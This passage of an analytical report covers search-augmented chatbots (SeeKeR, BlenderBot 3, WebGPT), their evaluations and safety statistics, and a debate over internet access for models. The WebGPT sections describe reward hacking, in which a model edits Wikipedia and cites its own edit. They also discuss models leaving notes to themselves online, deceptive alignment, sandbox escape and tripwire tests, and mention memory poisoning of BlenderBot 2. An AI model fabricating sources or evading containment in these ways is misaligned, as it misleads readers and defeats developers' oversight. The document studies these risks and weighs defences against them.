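- Offensive reply: it made a demeaning remark about people of certain nationalities. It had not searched, so the researchers blame its training text.

They also criticise the training data. Wizards had no guidelines on when to search, so each wizard's decision depended on what they already knew. Nobody checked whether the pages wizards used were accurate, and some hate speech remained in the conversations used to train the memory.

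### SeeKeR: one network, three steps

BlenderBot 2 had to find the relevant facts in five pages and turn them into conversation in a single step. SeeKeR separates these tasks by running the same network three times, with a special token to mark each task. The network first writes a search query, then copies the most relevant sentence or phrase from the top five pages, and finally writes the reply from the conversation and the copied text. Copying requires no new wording, so the model has less opportunity to invent anything, but it can still copy the wrong thing. In one conversation, SeeKeR gave the film director Wong Kar-wai's birth year as 1956, following the film database IMDb, while Wikipedia has 1958.

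In the SeeKeR paper, Shuster and colleagues report that crowdworkers rated 46% of SeeKeR's replies as knowledgeable, compared with 28% of BlenderBot 2's, and 90% as engaging, compared with 84%. The rates of factual errors were similar, at 3.9% for SeeKeR and 4.2% for BlenderBot 2.

The researchers also built versions of SeeKeR from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and had them continue a sentence about each of 100 news topics from January 2022. Annotators checked the results using a search engine.

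| Model | Contains something true | Contains something false | Mentions recent events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 14% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 58% | 62% | 4% |
| SeeKeR, 345 million | 34% | 54% | 13% |
| SeeKeR, 1.5 billion | 43% | 58% | 15% |

SeeKeR made false statements slightly less often than GPT-3, by a margin that could be chance with 100 topics, but GPT-3 made true ones more often. Shuster and colleagues are therefore only half right to conclude that SeeKeR beats GPT-3 on factuality despite being up to 500 times smaller. The comparison with GPT-2 of the same size is much stronger evidence that search helped. In one error, SeeKeR credited the critic Terry Teachout with *The New Jim Crow*, a book by Michelle Alexander. The page it had retrieved mentioned both writers, so copying out text before replying had not stopped the model from mixing up facts.

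### BlenderBot 3's modules

BlenderBot 3 extends SeeKeR's method to more steps. The two larger versions start from OPT, a family of language models that Meta had trained on about 180 billion tokens of text, including Reddit discussions. Shuster and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-175B, the largest, on roughly four million examples of the separate steps. For each message from the user, the program works as follows:

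1. The model decides from the last message alone whether to search.
2. If so, it writes a query from the whole conversation, the search engine returns pages, and the model copies out a relevant passage.
3. The model decides whether to consult its memory and, if so, picks a note from it.
4. If it needs neither, it picks out a topic mentioned earlier in the conversation.
5. It writes a reply using whatever the previous steps produced.

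In another step, the model writes to its memory. If a user says "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!", the model might store "I have a black cat." The model stores nothing if the message contains nothing worth keeping.

The chatbot has several safeguards, but none checks whether a reply is true. A separate network classifies text as safe or unsafe, and a list of keywords catches some of what it misses. The program checks both the user's message and the bot's reply, and changes the subject if either looks unsafe. It has prepared answers for self-harm and for medical subjects such as covid. The model was also trained on conversations in which a speaker recovers gracefully after saying something offensive.

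### Tests against its predecessors

Shuster and colleagues had crowdworkers compare BlenderBot 3 with the earlier systems, using the same kind of short conversation as in the SeeKeR paper. The original BlenderBot of 2020 could not search. Each cell gives the result from the SeeKeR paper, then the one from the BlenderBot 3 paper, published five months later.

| System | Knowledgeable | Factually incorrect | Engaging |
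|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 36% / 15% | 9.1% / 5.1% | 79% / 94% |
| BlenderBot 2 | 28% / 23% | 4.2% / 3.1% | 84% / 93% |
| SeeKeR | 46% / 41% | 3.9% / 3.8% | 90% / 84% |
| BlenderBot 3, 175 billion | – / 46% | – / 2.1% | – / 88% |

The engagement ranking reversed between the two papers, although the same laboratory used the same setup. SeeKeR was rated the most engaging of the three older systems in the first test and the least engaging in the second. Engagement ratings evidently depend heavily on who is judging. The finding that SeeKeR and BlenderBot 3 use more knowledge than their predecessors is much more reliable.

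At the launch, Shuster and colleagues announced that BlenderBot 3 was factually incorrect 47% less often than BlenderBot 2. But the technical report gives rates of 3.1% for BlenderBot 2 and 2.1% for BlenderBot 3, a reduction of about a third, and does not mark the difference as statistically significant.

A second test compared BlenderBot 3 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, on questions about the news of July 2022. Judges found BlenderBot 3's answers more current in 82% of pairs and more specific in 76%, but rated the two models about equally truthful (51% to 49%). They judged specificity by choosing the answer that was "easier to invalidate", so a high score is not purely a strength. InstructGPT often replied that it had heard nothing about the subject, and such a reply is hard to invalidate.

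### August 2022

Meta opened the demonstration on Friday 5 August and advertised it. Users had to be adults in the United States, acknowledge that the bot was for research and entertainment only and could make untrue or offensive statements, and promise not to deliberately provoke offensive ones. The terms let Meta publish conversations for research, after removing identifying details, unless the user unticked a box.

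Within days, users and reporters had published the bot's antisemitic remarks and its false claims about the 2020 presidential election. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, wrote on 8 August that it was "painful to see some of these offensive responses", but that public demonstrations were important for building robust systems. She also pointed to Meta's warning at the launch that the bot could still make rude or offensive comments (Fortune, 2022).

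The warning was accurate, and the promise not to provoke the bot made some users partly responsible, but neither settles whether Meta should have exposed people to it. At the launch, Shuster and colleagues justified the public release by saying that researchers cannot predict or simulate every conversation in a research setting. Hired raters like Sparrow's can search for failures in private, but they may try different things than the public would. Meta was more cautious about sharing the weights of its largest model than about letting the public talk to the bot, and restricted that model to researchers who applied for access.

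### What 286 flags can show

Pineau reported that Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. A quarter of participants had given feedback on 260,000 bot messages, flagging 0.11% as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic.

Users flag a message only if they notice a problem, object to it, press a button and choose a reason. Someone who has coaxed the bot into an antisemitic remark may take a screenshot instead of flagging it. The flags also don't record how bad a remark was. A false claim about an election would belong under "Nonsensical / Incorrect", so even a perfect count of inappropriate messages would leave it out.

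Meta later collected data to test the users' flags. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers judged messages from the first 15 weeks of the demonstration, with three people judging each message. They found 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, about ten times the rate at which users had flagged them. They also rated all 2,272 messages that users had flagged as inappropriate, and judged 45.8% of them good.

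These figures suggest that users flagged at most about 4% of the bot's inappropriate messages. The bot sent about 2.76 million messages in that period, of which 1.1%, or around 30,000, were inappropriate. Crowdworkers considered about 1,230 of the 2,272 flagged messages bad for any reason. If the 1.1% rate also held during the first weekend, the 260,000 messages sent then included nearly 3,000 inappropriate ones rather than 286.

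A rate per message also doesn't show how many conversations included an inappropriate message, because the average conversation contained 12 messages from the bot. Xu and colleagues call a conversation adversarial if Meta's safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of conversations met this definition. In these, 2.4% of the bot's messages were inappropriate, compared with 0.6% in the rest. If inappropriate messages were randomly distributed, about 28% of adversarial conversations and 7% of ordinary ones would contain at least one. They probably cluster, which would make both figures lower.

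Volunteers' flags are more useful for showing what kinds of problems bother people and for supplying training examples. Developers can also use them to compare two versions of a bot, provided that similar people use both.

### Learning from users, including hostile ones

Meta advertised BlenderBot 3 as a bot that improves through conversation, but its weights did not change while people talked to it. The researchers planned to collect conversations and retrain the model in large batches, so users could not teach it abuse as they chatted, as they had with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. The offensive remarks of the first weekend therefore came from the released system and what users typed in the same conversation.

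Two companion studies prepared for the retraining. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) compared kinds of feedback. Crowdworkers asked bots for help with about 1,000 tasks and gave a good or bad rating, a comment in their own words, or a correction to the step that had failed, such as a better search query. The table shows how each kind of feedback affected two models with about 3 billion parameters, measured by the share of replies that crowdworkers rated good.

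| Training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments in the user's own words | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good or bad, used to choose among candidate replies | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Good or bad, used by Director | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better final replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the step that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections and Director | 47.0% | 59.1% |

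Director adds a classifier to the language model. At each token, the language model estimates what is likely to come next, the classifier estimates whether it would lead to a bad reply, and the program combines the two estimates. The launch announcement presented BlenderBot 3 as a combination of SeeKeR and Director, but according to the technical report, the released version used the corrections and did not yet use Director.

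Corrections worked best, as one would expect when a system has several steps, because a thumbs-down on a wrong answer doesn't show whether the query, the page or the wording caused the error. But corrections also take the most effort, and the researchers feared that asking the public for them would drive people away.

The second study, by Ju and colleagues (2022), dealt with users who deliberately give false feedback, whom the researchers call trolls. Its methods train a classifier on part of the data and look for labels elsewhere that contradict its predictions. They then either discard the individual examples that disagree or distrust every label from a user who disagrees often. In a benchmark where half the users were trolls, ordinary training raised the classifier's error rate from 4% to 31%. Discarding individual examples reduced it to 19%, and judging users as well as examples reduced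 it to 12%. Knowing exactly which users were trolls would have given 8%. Judging users helps because trolls tend to keep giving false feedback, so weak evidence from many of their labels can be combined.

### The released conversations and BlenderBot 3x

In June 2023 Meta published more than 353,000 conversations from the demonstration, with 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Xu and colleagues used the conversations from 5 August to 17 November 2022. Meta does not seem to have announced a closing date for the demonstration, but the published data includes later conversations, so it was still running after 17 November.

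The public's feedback was noisy but usable. A reward model trained on 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public agreed with crowdworkers 80.7% of the time. Removing suspicious users raised this only to 82.0%, a much smaller gain than on the benchmark with simulated trolls. A reward model trained on 23,000 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and one trained on both kinds of data reached 89.2%. Since crowdworkers also supplied the test labels, the comparison favours training on their judgements.

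The researchers then used a reward model to label the bot's old messages as good or bad. They trained new models to imitate the good ones and to make each token of the bad ones less probable relative to likely alternatives. With the 3-billion-parameter version, the share of replies that the reward model rated good rose from 83.3% to 90.4%, and to 94.5% after a second round. The same reward model labeled the training data and scored the replies, so overoptimization could account for part of the gain. Word overlap with replies written by experts also rose, but only from 16.5 to 17.8 out of 100. Training the model to imitate the human users' messages made it worse, which is unsurprising given that crowdworkers rated only 66% of those messages good, against 83% of the bot's.

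People judged the final model, BlenderBot 3x, and rated 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

This training improved conversation but made the small model less safe. In the most hostile test conversations, its share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers then taught it to answer unsafe messages with a fixed sentence proposing a change of subject. This raised the share of safe replies to 99.4%, but the model changed the subject constantly, and the reward model rated only 39.7% of its replies good. The researchers fixed this by varying the sentence, mentioning the topic in it, and also training the model not to use it in harmless conversations. After these changes, 99.6% of replies were safe and 90.4% were rated good.

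They also retrained the separate safety classifier. Its F1 score for detecting unsafe text, which accounts for both missed unsafe messages and false alarms, rose from 51 to 98 on messages from the demonstration. The old classifier had already let through all the failures in this data, so the test was bound to be hard for it. The new classifier scored slightly better or about the same on three older test sets, but the score fell from 86 to 79 on a fourth, a collection of deliberately tricky messages.

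### Search, base model or memory?

In the companion study, crowdworkers who disliked a reply said whether it needed a better search query, better use of the search results, or a better final reply. Each figure is a share of all the replies from that system.

| System | Good replies | Query at fault | Results at fault | Final reply at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 24.8% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 22.8% |
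| BlenderBot 2 | 33.2% | 12.1% | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| SeeKeR | 49.3% | 11.9% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| OPT-175B, prompted with examples | 43.0% | 8.0% | 18.5% | 15.4% |
| BlenderBot 3 | 64.8% | 7.5% | 11.6% | 8.2% |

About 70% of BlenderBot 3's classified errors fall in the two search columns, but these columns record what crowdworkers thought would have improved a reply, which is not always what caused the error. Crowdworkers blamed search queries for 12% of BlenderBot 1's replies, even though it cannot search. BlenderBot 3 had also trained on conversations from the same set of tasks, which gave it an advantage over the other models.

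Individual cases were easier to diagnose, because a user could click on a message to see the query, the page and the copied text. When BlenderBot 3 talked about the Thunderbolt, a roller coaster on Coney Island, its search found a Wikipedia passage giving the date of its demolition, but the model misread the passage and its reply did not reflect this. When it claimed to have taste buds, it was probably imitating the people in its training conversations.

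The best evidence suggests that BlenderBot 3's offensive replies came from its base model. Shuster and colleagues switched off the outer safeguards, gave several models hateful messages, and used a classifier to judge the replies. It flagged 42.6% of replies from the large BlenderBot 3 and 43.1% of those from OPT-175B prompted with examples, so fine-tuning had hardly changed this behaviour. The 3-billion-parameter version had the same fine-tuning but a different base model, and the classifier flagged only 13.9% of its replies. The two base models differ in both size and training text, so we can't tell from this test which difference mattered. On harmless messages, the large model was the safest of those tested, with tools flagging 1.1% of its replies.

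None of this shows where the remarks of August 2022 came from. A false claim about the election could have come from a web page, from OPT's training data, or from a user's message earlier in the conversation. Pineau's statement gave rates but did not trace any particular remark to its source.

Memory is the least studied of the three. The model writes its notes from what the user says, and nothing in the design checks them against a source. If a user mixes a false statement about the world with a personal detail, the model may save both and later repeat the falsehood as fact, as security researchers have since demonstrated with BlenderBot 2. Such an error is harder to notice than a bad search result because it can appear long after the message that caused it, and there is no web page to check. BlenderBot 3 let users read its stored notes, but the crowdworkers' form had no category for memory,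 so Meta's figures cannot show how many bad replies came from it.

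## Judging the risk of live internet access

Neither BlenderBot 3 nor WebGPT could change the web pages it read, though BlenderBot 3's offensive remarks could upset the people who read them. WebGPT's developers still considered whether a model that browses the real internet might harm people who never use it, and judged the risk to be very low. People who follow AI safety argued online about that judgement in 2021 and 2022.

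### The developers' case

Nakano and colleagues gave WebGPT live access to the web, both during training and when it answered questions, so that it could give up-to-date answers on a wide range of subjects. But they saw a danger in what it might do to get a good score. For example, if the browser had let it fill in forms, the model could have edited Wikipedia and then cited its own edit as a reliable-looking reference.

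The model could learn to fabricate a source without being taught to. Suppose that in one of many thousands of training sessions, it happens to edit a web page to support its answer, then quotes the new sentence. The reward model receives a relevant extract from a trusted site and gives the answer a high score. RL then makes every action in that session more probable, including the edit. The human demonstrators would never have done this, but Nakano and colleagues thought that RL would probably reinforce it once the model had done it by chance.

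The same incentive that leads a model to pick convincing references could lead it to edit an article to support its answer, which would also mislead everyone who later reads the article. Best-of-n sampling would not train the model to make such edits, but it would favour sessions in which the model had made one. It also opens up to 64 live sessions for a single answer, and discarding the other answers does not undo changes made in their sessions.

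WebGPT's developers thought it was safe for two reasons. First, the browser allowed only search queries and existing links, so the model had no direct way to edit a page. Second, the model seemed far too weak to use this limited access to gain more. They cited Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society* for the possibility that a capable enough system might do so.

The second reason weakens as models improve. Nakano and colleagues therefore proposed that developers of more capable models should need stronger evidence of safety before connecting those models to the web, even during training. They did not specify how much evidence a given level of capability would require.

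They also suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early, but didn't describe one. For the Wikipedia case, engineers could put a private copy of an encyclopedia in the training environment, with an edit form that appears to work. No question would require the form, so any attempt to use it would be a warning sign of exploitative behaviour.

A test like this can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model misuses the form in one session out of 10,000, a run of 1,000 test sessions has about a 10% chance of catching it, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 sessions. The test finds only misbehaviour that somebody thought to test for. A model that can recognise the copy may also behave differently there.

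### Whether following a link is harmless

When a browser follows a link, it sends the website a GET request. Under web standards, a GET request should only fetch information, while other kinds of request can create, change or delete it. The safety of restricting WebGPT to existing links therefore depended on websites following these standards.

One commenter objected that opening a link can have side effects on many sites. On some, it can log a user out, delete a file or ban somebody from a forum. Browsers used to load links in advance to save time, but they became more cautious partly because this caused such accidents. OpenAI had acknowledged when it announced WebGPT that following links can have side effects.

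Most of the damaging links would probably have failed for WebGPT, because sites normally require a login to delete a file, and the model couldn't fill in a login form. Some links work without a login, though, such as a one-click unsubscribe link that somebody has pasted into a public page. The model also wrote its own search queries, so it could send text out. These gaps in the restriction were real, but small for a model that was only trying to answer questions on topics such as autumn leaves and swear words.

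### Precedent and habit

Most critics didn't claim that WebGPT itself was dangerous. One of the most persistent objected to the direction of the research, though they agreed that connecting GPT-3 to the internet carried no risk at the model's level of ability. Training a model by RL in a browser rewards it for acting effectively where some actions have permanent effects and nobody can supervise every action. This critic expected the paper mainly to lead more people to do the same with stronger models.

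Another critic called keeping an AI off the internet the bare minimum precaution, and wrote as if OpenAI had taken no precautions. A reader replied that there has to be some threshold for which AI programs are too risky to connect, since otherwise nobody could run any of them on a connected computer, and that OpenAI had at least explained why it thought WebGPT fell below that threshold.

The same reader saw a better argument behind the complaint, that risky research tends to be done by whoever underestimates the risk. Suppose a project is slightly too dangerous to attempt, and ten laboratories each have a 20% chance of judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one goes ahead. A developer's sincere belief that its project is safe is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the developers who believed otherwise have dropped out.

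The critics wanted laboratories to get into the habit of isolating models while mistakes would do little harm. Many plans for making advanced AI safe include a period when models could do serious damage but could not yet break out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and laboratories will need to be good at isolation by then. The critics also thought partial restrictions help, because a model with less contact with the world has fewer chances to learn how to manipulate people. One participant added that isolation can let a model become an expert in its task while remaining ignorant of much that would help it do harm.

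Participants disagreed about how far the laboratories planned to rely on isolation. A critic pointed to a post in which OpenAI said that models doing alignment research would not need unrestricted internet access. Another participant interpreted this as a way to keep a model well behaved during training, and thought that hardly anyone at the leading laboratories was counting on a sandbox to contain a hostile model.

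### What the defenders replied

*Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, a post explaining part of the motivation for WebGPT, addresses the worry about letting AI "out of the box". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) It argues that a more capable model needs less access to cause harm, so only very heavy restrictions would meaningfully improve safety, and these would make research much more costly. The post recommends assessing the risks before each project and monitoring the model, which also gives laboratories practice while the stakes are low.

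The critic quoted above found this baffling, because if a capable model can do great harm with very little access, that seems to be a reason to restrict access more. The objection is fair, since the first half of the argument shows only that weak restrictions don't work. Whether to use strong ones depends on how their drawbacks compare with the harm they would prevent, which neither side estimated. The post suggests a clear line at tasks that can't be done without real-world side effects, and advises careful thought before training a model on them. WebGPT did not cross this line, since it never had to change a web page to answer a question.

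The fullest defence came from someone who had taken part in informal discussions of WebGPT's risks. They estimated the project's direct risk at less than 0.1% of the risk from all of OpenAI's activities, with nearly all the rest coming from training more intelligent models and releasing them to the public. The critic thought 1% was more reasonable, partly because the project occupied 4–5% of OpenAI's research staff. Much of the gap arose because the defender's figure covered only direct risk. The defender agreed that including indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI raise money, would move the estimate back towards the project's share of OpenAI's work.

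The defender also thought that isolation sacrifices too much usefulness. A model without tools has to be more intelligent to do the same work, and the defender considered intelligence the main source of danger. The defender therefore preferred "dumber models doing more useful things".

Lazaridou and colleagues found that a small model with search can answer some kinds of question more accurately than a much larger model without it, which is some evidence that tools can substitute for size. The result doesn't show that the smaller model with search is safer. Developers can also give tools to larger models, and they did.

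The defender also argued that a model able to do serious harm through the internet could probably do it without internet access. Such a model would also be helping to write its developer's software and train its successors, which would give it better opportunities to do harm than a web browser. If everyone relied on the sandbox, a single leak could be catastrophic. The defender wanted developers to build models that would not cause harm when given the chance, and thought internet restrictions added very little to that.

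The two also disagreed about what WebGPT's training rewarded. The defender pointed out that RL scored the quality of answers and browsing, not the long-term consequences of what the model did online. This makes training less likely to produce a model with plans for the outside world. But a model could make the Wikipedia edit without such plans, since a reward for good answers is enough to reinforce an edit that makes an answer look good.

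The defender and the critic came closest to agreeing about learning from failures. The defender expected that if a successor to WebGPT were caught exploiting its reward, the field would learn a lot from the example with almost no downside. The critic supported looking for such behaviour early, but wanted much stronger safeguards and a clear statement that this kind of research would soon have to stop. The defender conceded that an impressive demonstration might attract more people and money to the area, and could imagine this making publication harmful on balance, but did not hold that view.

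### Whether Facebook had already done it

One participant in the debate noticed that Facebook AI Research had published its search-augmented chatbot some months before OpenAI published WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues did not cite the earlier work. If OpenAI was following others, its paper can't have sped up the field as much as the critics feared.

The critic answered that Facebook's system was different in kind, because it only added documents to the model's input, while WebGPT could start new searches and click on links. Others pointed out that Facebook's system did write its own queries, although it used a separately trained network to do so. One of them thought the number of networks hardly mattered, since the system as a whole behaves much the same.

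| Kind of access | What the system can send out | Possible outside effect |
|---|---|---|
| Search results added to the input (Facebook, 2021) | A query to a search engine | The search company receives the text |
| Search and existing links (WebGPT) | Queries, and requests for pages that already have a link | A badly designed site changes something when a page is opened |
| General tools, such as running programs | Almost any request, with any data | Anything the sites and accounts it reaches will permit |

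The critic was right to separate the table's first two rows in a debate about side effects, because a search query can't trigger a link that deletes a file. The earlier paper matters more on the question of precedent. It shows that a second laboratory had independently seen the value of search, and so would probably have gone further without OpenAI's example. Neither system took the largest step in the table, which is the one to general tools.

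### Reading the web and writing to it

Some of the critics' worries apply much more to general tools than to WebGPT's browser. The most persistent critic pointed out that many safety plans rely on a model being unable to carry information from one run to the next, and thought direct internet access would make such transfers nearly impossible to prevent. A model that can post text online can leave itself notes and read them later. WebGPT had no command for posting anything, and it could not look up what an earlier session had searched for. At most, it might have left a trace on a page that counts visitors.

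The defender thought that the plans the critic had in mind depend less on secure containment than on the other AI systems involved. In these plans, several models compete and report on one another, and developers reset them regularly. A model trying to cause harm would then have to get past the others, whether or not it had internet access.

They also disagreed about which training is more likely to produce deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to hide aims that its developers would reject. The critic thought that rewarding a model for human approval makes this more likely, especially when the model can take many different actions, some with permanent effects. The defender expected avoiding such training to be more dangerous, because developers would then have to scale up models trained only to predict text until they were far more intelligent.

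The critic's description of WebGPT as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet" is only partly right. OpenAI did train one version by RL on the live web, but the version that raters liked best learned to browse only from demonstrations, and a reward model chose among its answers. Leaving out RL would therefore have made the answers only slightly worse, at least with 64 attempts per question, and the model would still have browsed the web, with whatever side effects that had.

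### Whether the project was worth its risk

Whether the risk was acceptable also depends on the project's purpose. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* presents WebGPT as an early attempt at language models that are useful, as good as competing systems, and rarely state negligent falsehoods. WebGPT's project lead wrote in the online discussion that the aim was to explore truthfulness and scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise models on work that is hard to check. The post adds that if the risk became more of a concern, there would be other ways to pursue truthful models that involve less interaction with the outside world. GopherCite's approach was somewhat like this, since its model wrote answers from retrieved documents without controlling the search.

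A rising burden of proof works only if developers act on the evidence. The defender believed that strong arguments for the risk would probably have stopped WebGPT, because people on the team had considered the question and would have reached a different conclusion. Another commenter concluded instead that the organisations able to build AGI will not isolate it, so nobody should make plans that rely on isolation. WebGPT can't settle this disagreement, because the main critic and the main defender both thought its direct risk was small, and so the project never tested whether OpenAI would give up promising work because of a danger.

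WebGPT also combined limited access with limited ability, so we can't tell from its record which of the two kept it safe. To test how safe link-following is by itself, researchers would have to give a much more capable model WebGPT's short list of commands, with tripwires in place, and see whether it can do harm with them. A clean result would not show that general tools are safe, because many of them can change things as well as read them. For the same reason, harm done by an agent that can run programs would not show that link-following is dangerous.
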